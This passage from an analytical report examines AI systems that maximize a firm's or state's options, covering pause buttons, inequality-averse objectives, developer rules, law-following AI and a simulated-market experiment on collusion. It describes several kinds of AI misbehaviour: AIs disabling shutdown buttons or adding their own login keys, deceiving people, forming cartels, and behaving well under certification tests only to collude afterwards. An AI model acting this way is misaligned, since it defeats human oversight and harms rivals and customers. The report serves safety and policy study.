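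The two conditions nearly agree when ξη is close to zero, but they diverge quickly for larger values. The table uses ξη = 1 and γ = 0.99.

| Value of the AI's help (y − x) | Most frequent pauses allowed, by the published condition | By the main text's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1 step in 2 | 1 step in 3 |
| 5 bits | 1 step in 5 | 1 step in 31 |
| 10 bits | 1 step in 10 | 1 step in 1,000 |

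A very useful AI might therefore disable the pause button even if it expected pauses to be rare. The change also makes the AI less likely to leave the destroy button enabled.

The result does not apply directly to firms or states, because Heitzig and Potham's objective covers individual humans. But the proof involves only one person, and the calculation would be the same if that person were a firm. How much of the result applies to a firm then depends on how the firm's situation differs from a person's.

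A large firm makes thousands of separate decisions, so the AI's help could add hundreds of bits, while a pause button would add only one. At 500 bits, even the published condition allows pauses in only about one step in 500. If the firm dismissed the staff who could run the business without the AI, the gap would grow and the AI would have a stronger reason to disable the button. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI plan as if it might break down at any time, which should discourage it from making people so dependent on it.

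Who holds the button also matters. In the proof, the person who can press it is the one whose power counts. If a court or regulator holds it instead, the button gives the firm no new choice, and each expected pause is a loss. The AI then has a reason to disable the button, even if it expects the court to use it very rarely, unless the penalties for doing so would take away more of the firm's options than the pauses would. Under Heitzig and Potham's full objective, judges and members of the public would count as well, so a button in their hands would have some value, which an AI that served only the firm would ignore.

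The owner's button is safer from being disconnected by the AI, because an owner who profits from the AI will seldom want to pause it, so p is small and the AI can leave the button connected. The AI's willingness to be paused is therefore least reassuring when the AI harms outsiders and its owner does not want to stop it.

A rogue AI with a goal of its own gains nothing from leaving choices to a person, so a shutdown button is only a risk to it, whether its owner or an outsider holds the button. This is the usual argument that a goal-directed AI would avoid shutdown, and the power-seeking theorems support it under certain conditions. An AI that gathers power for an institution should therefore be easier for its owner to interrupt than a rogue AI, but an outsider might find it just as hard to stop.

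Whatever the AI has a reason to do, engineers can put an off switch out of its reach, and a regulator could require a firm to do so. However, an AI backed by an institution can still oppose the switch's use by lawful means, such as having the firm's lawyers appeal a shutdown order.

### Final goals, means and beneficiaries

An AI can seek power for its own sake, for someone else, both, or neither. The table gives an example and the main safeguard for each case.

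| | Power held for an institution | Power held by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Power as the final goal | An AI with the goal of maximizing a firm's options leases every site that its rival could use. Main safeguard: courts and regulators that do not depend on the firm. | An AI trained to widen a firm's options instead learns to collect access for itself, and keeps it after the work is done. Main safeguard: tests before deployment of whether it gives up access it no longer needs. |
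| Power as a means | An AI told to make money offers rivals a discount if they follow its prices, as Claude Opus 5 did in Vending-Bench. Main safeguard: penalties for the owner that are larger than the expected gain. | An AI that administers a server adds its own login key so that nobody can interrupt its task. Main safeguard: an owner who limits its permissions and can shut it down. |

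## Changing the objective or constraining its use

An AI that maximizes one firm's options can harm a rival because the rival's options do not count in its objective. A developer could add the rival's options to the objective or limit how hard the AI pursues the firm's. Developers, courts and regulators could also leave the objective unchanged and restrict what the AI may do.

### Counting the bystander's options

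Yang and colleagues tested the simplest change, an assistant that maximizes the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 grid layouts in which each person had to pick up a key before a goal gave any reward. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, a far higher share than on the other grids. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also collected more reward, but the user collected significantly less.

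In the earlier example of the two shops, this objective would favour the new road, which gives the firm and its rival 6 bits in total, over the exclusive leases, which give them 3. But the total does not depend on who holds the options, so the AI would sign the leases if they gave the firm 7 bits and the rival none.

Yang and colleagues point out that no weighting of the two parties is obviously right. The assistant also has to know which actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic when there are several, and a large firm affects thousands of people it knows almost nothing about.

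### An objective that penalizes inequality

Heitzig and Potham designed an objective in which one person's gains cannot easily make up for another's losses:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

Here, I is a person's power in bits, on the goal-based measure, and the sum runs over everyone the AI affects. The parameter ξ (xi) sets how averse the AI is to inequality. With ξ = 1, a person with no power adds 1 to the sum, a person with 1 bit adds ½, and a person with 3 bits adds ⅛. A smaller sum gives a higher P. For two people with 3 bits and 1 bit, P is −log₂(⅛ + ½), or about 0.68.

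| Power of the two people | Sum of their power | P (with ξ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits and 2 bits | 4 bits | 1 |
| 3 bits and 1 bit | 4 bits | 0.68 |
| 4 bits and 0 bits | 4 bits | −0.09 |
| 20 bits and 0 bits | 20 bits | just below 0 |

Once one person has nothing, P stays below zero however powerful the other becomes. If each shop in the earlier example has a single owner with no other sources of power, P is 1 at the start, −0.17 with the leases and 2 with the road. The AI would build the road, and would rather do nothing than sign the leases.

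The protection weakens as the number of people grows. Heitzig and Potham prove that if everyone has 1 bit, gains by up to 2^ξ − 1 other people can never justify taking one person's only bit. With ξ = 1, that covers only one other person. If three people had 1 bit each, the AI would take one person's bit if this raised both of the others above 2 bits. To protect each person against gains by a million others, ξ has to be about 20. At that value, P depends almost entirely on whoever has the least power, so the AI would put nearly all its effort into helping that person.

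Only individuals count in this formula, so a firm's options matter only through what people can do. A merger that gave a company ten new choices but helped nobody attain a goal would add nothing to the sum. The company's bankruptcy would matter to the extent that its workers, owners and customers lost power. A rich owner would get little weight, since someone with 30 bits adds about a billionth to the sum. An AI with this objective would no longer be maximizing the firm's options.

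Heitzig and Potham expect that the AI might also deceive people about one another when this helps those people attain their goals. During a bank run, for example, it might tell each depositor that the others were leaving their money in. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for such deception.

The experimental evidence does not yet cover inequality. In all five training runs of Heitzig and Potham's 2025 test, a simulated robot in a grid learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside so that a person could pass, without knowing where the person wanted to go. But the grid had only one person, so the part of the formula that compares people had no effect.

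### Caps, floors and soft maximization

A simpler change is to stop rewarding the AI once its principal has enough options. Suppose a developer caps the firm's score at 3 bits. The AI then has no reason to expand the firm indefinitely, but the leases and the road both take the firm from 2 bits to 3, so the cap doesn't help the AI choose between them. The AI may also still act against the rival after reaching the cap. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the rival will lower the firm's score by a bit, the expected score is 2.9, and the AI can gain 0.1 by getting rid of the rival.

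A cap in bits also has the same weakness as the measure it limits. The bakery could reach a 5-bit cap by buying the printer for its bread bags, and the AI would then have no reason to help it open a second shop.

A developer could set a floor on everyone else's options instead of a cap on the principal's. Heitzig and Potham mention an AI that pursues some other goal on condition that aggregate human power never falls, but warn that such a rule may be impossible to satisfy. In a recession, people might lose options whatever the AI did. A developer can avoid this problem by comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the AI. But a separate floor for each person would forbid a lot of ordinary competition, because a rival loses options when its customers switch to a better product.

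Heitzig and Potham chose soft maximization, in which the AI usually picks actions with high scores but sometimes picks others. The probability of an action is proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is its score in bits and β sets how strongly the AI favours high scores. With β = 1, an action that scores one bit more than another is twice as likely. They chose this partly because their measure probably misses some important aspects of power, and an AI that maximized it fully might sacrifice those aspects completely.

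Soft maximization works best when the differences in score are small and the AI faces few decisions. Suppose a firm's AI makes one choice a week among 100 actions. One of them would ruin a rival and scores one bit more than each of the other 99. An AI that fully maximized its score would choose the harmful action in the first week. A soft maximizer with β = 1 would have about a 2% chance of choosing it each week, but about a 65% chance of choosing it at least once in a year. If the harmful action scored ten bits more than the others, the soft maximizer would choose it in the first week about nine times in ten.

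### Why would a firm or state accept these limits?

A firm has no obvious reason to buy an AI that protects its rivals, especially if the AI then serves the firm less well. Yang and colleagues' test, in which the user lost reward, suggests that this might happen. A state at odds with its neighbour has even less reason to use an AI that takes the neighbour's options into account.

But firms and states sometimes accept limits that bind their rivals too. Neither state in the missile example would disarm alone, but both would gain from a rule that bound them equally. A dominant firm with no dangerous rivals would be harder to persuade, because a shared limit would reduce its options without giving it anything in return.

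An AI developer could impose the same limits on all its customers, or the law could impose them on all developers. A developer acting alone would lose business to less strict competitors, and customers could switch to a model they can download and modify. A legal requirement would reduce that problem, at least within the country that imposed it.

### What developers tell their models

Leading developers already publish rules about power, but these restrict a model's conduct and do not measure anyone's options. Anthropic released a 79-page "constitution" for its Claude models in January 2026. Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to assist with "actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic itself makes the request (quoted in Abiri 2026, *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*). Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters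 and an employee who refuses to violate antitrust law.

To judge whether a gain in power is illegitimate, Anthropic tells Claude to consider whether someone is gaining it by a fair process, whether courts, elections and the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. A plan to close parliament would fail this test. A firm that openly signed exclusive leases on every site its rival could use would probably pass, even though the rival would have no options left.

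OpenAI's rules are more specific. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, the company commits not to let its models facilitate persecution or mass surveillance, undermine human autonomy, or erode participation in civic processes. It also sets "root" rules that customers cannot override, including some against breaking the law. The updates of December 2025 and August 2026 mostly concerned teenagers and the accuracy of answers, and the company's *Model Release Notes* mention no change on concentration of power.

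Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not want its models to make broad judgments about which requests are good for society. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI's models therefore have less basis for refusing to help a firm gain power lawfully. Anthropic's wording covers more cases but leaves more to the judgment of a model that Anthropic trained.

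Abiri, a law professor, objects that no public body had a say in Anthropic's principles. Anthropic showed that public input is possible in 2023, when it helped about 1,000 Americans write principles for an AI. Only about half of their principles overlapped with Anthropic's. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* adds that Anthropic's constitution is a tool for training the model, not a source of legal liability. If so, a company that lost its business because Claude ignored the constitution could not sue Anthropic on that basis.

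Written principles also do not reliably control what a model does. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*. Five months after Anthropic published the comparison with an employee who respects antitrust law, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in most of its simulated markets. The model may have suspected that the markets were not real, but a firm still could not count on the constitution to keep its pricing legal.

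### AI that must obey the law

Some legal scholars want AI agents to refuse illegal orders, as a conscientious employee would. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that an agent should be loyal to its principal only within the law. They would require this at least where the stakes are high, as in government, and for core laws such as constitutional rights and criminal prohibitions. They add that the law could give AI agents duties without giving them a person's rights. Programmers would not have to translate statutes into code, because language models can read them.

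Requiring an AI to follow the law differs from making crime expensive. In the earlier wholesale business example, an AI that treated fines as a cost would go ahead with a well-hidden supplier scheme because the expected fine was smaller than the profit. If the scheme is illegal, a law-following AI would refuse it even if nobody could find out.

The proposal could also restore an old obstacle to coups. If robots refused unlawful orders, plotters would face the same problem as the Soviet hardliners whose 1991 coup failed partly because some troops would not obey them.

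A law-following AI could still pursue every lawful route to power, including most exclusive contracts and lobbying. It could also help its principal change the law and then do what had been illegal. In March 1933 the German parliament, with its Communist members in prison or in hiding and stormtroopers in the building, voted to let Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself. An AI that had to obey the law would have needed to decide whether that vote was valid.

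Many ordinary cases are also uncertain. The legality of an exclusive contract under competition law can depend on how much of the market it closes off and whether customers benefit, and courts may take years to decide. An AI would be of little use to a business if it refused everything doubtful, but accepting anything legally arguable would make it behave much like an aggressive corporate lawyer.

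### Competition law and liability

Firms cannot escape the law just by delegating decisions to software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Liability law helps people less when they lose only options. The European Union's new product liability rules, which cover software and apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, let individuals claim for injury, damaged property and lost data. A shop that can no longer find a site has suffered none of these. It would have to rely on competition law and show that the firm's conduct was unlawful.

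Competition law also has a gap, because it mostly permits tacit collusion. Riemer and colleagues argue in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* that this made sense when people set prices, because people find it hard to coordinate without talking. AI agents may find it much easier. California recently made it easier to bring a collusion case without direct evidence of a conspiracy. Riemer and colleagues would go further and presume that reasoning agents collude unless a firm shows otherwise by having its agent pass tests in simulated markets before it sets real prices.

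Critics reply that this would hold machines to a stricter standard than human managers, who may lawfully watch a competitor's prices and match them. They also doubt that simple simulated markets predict behaviour in real ones. If they are right, a certificate would also be less reliable, because it would depend on similar simulations. An agent that recognized the test could price competitively during it and collude afterwards. Certification would be more convincing if regulators also checked the agent's prices once it was in use.

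A pricing certificate would also miss the exclusive contracts and acquisitions that an option-maximizing AI would probably prefer to stable cartels. Authorities can already review large mergers before they happen, but they usually learn about exclusive contracts only when someone complains.

### Enforced rules and written rules in a simulated market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents respond more to penalties than to written principles. Two AI-run firms repeatedly chose how much to produce of two goods, and the price of each good fell as total output rose (a Cournot market). Firms in such a market can collude by dividing it, with each specializing in one good.

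The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each against a copy of itself and against the other two. They ran 90 markets under each of three conditions. The first had no rules, and the second added a written ban on collusion to the instructions. In the third, a monitoring program looked for signs of market division and imposed penalties. The penalties began with warnings and rose to fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of a round's profits, with suspension from the market as a last resort. Firms could reduce their penalties by competing again.

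| | No rules | Written rules only | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe market division | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe market division | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made no reliable difference on average. It seemed to help when Grok-4 Fast played against itself, but GPT-5 Mini divided the market more with the ban than without it. Enforcement reduced market division in all six pairings. The result for the written ban fits with the pricing experiment by Riemer and colleagues, in which agents told to avoid collusion charged nearly the monopoly price.

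The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalties, because some of the improvement may have come from feedback. Firms in the enforced condition also received a notice every round about their status and how to recover from a penalty, whereas the written ban never changed. The monitoring program also looked for much the same concentration and specialization that the researchers used to score collusion, so the agents had a direct incentive to improve their collusion scores. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

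The score also doesn't measure harm to customers. The experiment builds on an earlier one in which each firm could make one good for $40 and the other for $50. Firms there often settled on about 80 units of their cheaper good and 5 of the other, which this scoring system would class as severe. At those quantities, the earlier experiment's demand formula gives a price of about $57.50 for each good. If the two firms had each chosen their best output independently, the price would have been about $63.30, so customers were better off with the divided market. The new results are good evidence that enforcement can change the conduct it targets, but weaker evidence that it protects customers.

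Real authorities would also find it much harder to detect violations. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues base their penalties on a standard condition for deterrence:

p × S ≥ Δπ

where p is the probability that a violation leads to a penalty, S is the size of the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. Their program saw every firm's output in every round, and it took action in 81 of the 90 markets. Under US antitrust law, successful private plaintiffs receive three times their losses. If those losses equal the cartel's extra profit, the condition holds only when at least one cartel in three has to pay.

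An option-maximizing AI would respond to these penalties differently. A fine would matter only if the firm could have used the money to buy options, so a rich firm's AI might ignore it. Suspension would be a stronger deterrent because a suspended firm cannot choose how much to sell. To restrain such an AI, regulators should therefore threaten to restrict what the firm can do, for example by withdrawing its licence, at least when the firm has plenty of cash.

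### Which of these limits bind states?

A state can avoid most of the limits that would work on a firm. It can train its own model or modify one it has downloaded, so a developer's choice of objective would not bind it. It also makes the law, and fines deter it only weakly when taxpayers pay them.

Developers' rules are also weaker for military customers. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, and the company told *Time* that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on it. According to Abiri, when the Department of Defense demanded access for all lawful purposes in February 2026, Anthropic relied on its contract rather than its constitution. It refused to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department then declared the company a supply chain risk, a label no American company had received before,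 and Anthropic sued. In March, US forces were reportedly still using Claude to help identify targets in Iran because it was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove quickly.

Abiri concludes that even a principled company cannot constrain a state, though the episode does not quite prove this. A supplier can refuse a particular use, which may delay a government that has no good alternative. But a government can punish the supplier or find another, so a refusal is unlikely to hold for long unless other developers also refuse.

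Domestic law can bind a government when officials obey the courts. President Truman seized most of the US steel industry in 1952 to prevent a strike, and gave it back as soon as the Supreme Court ruled against him. A requirement that government AI obey the law could make such rulings harder to ignore, because a leader could not just order the AI to carry on. The requirement would need independent inspectors, because the government it restrains would also control the AI's training and instructions.

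None of this protects people in other countries, and no international authority can fine or suspend a great power the way the monitoring program did in the simulated market. States can still bind one another by agreement. Under a treaty signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and inspected each other's bases. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

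Inspectors would find it harder to verify an AI's objective than to count missiles, because a state could copy, alter or hide the AI. A treaty on option-maximizing AI would probably have to restrict more visible things, such as the weapons an AI may control or the data centres that could train one.
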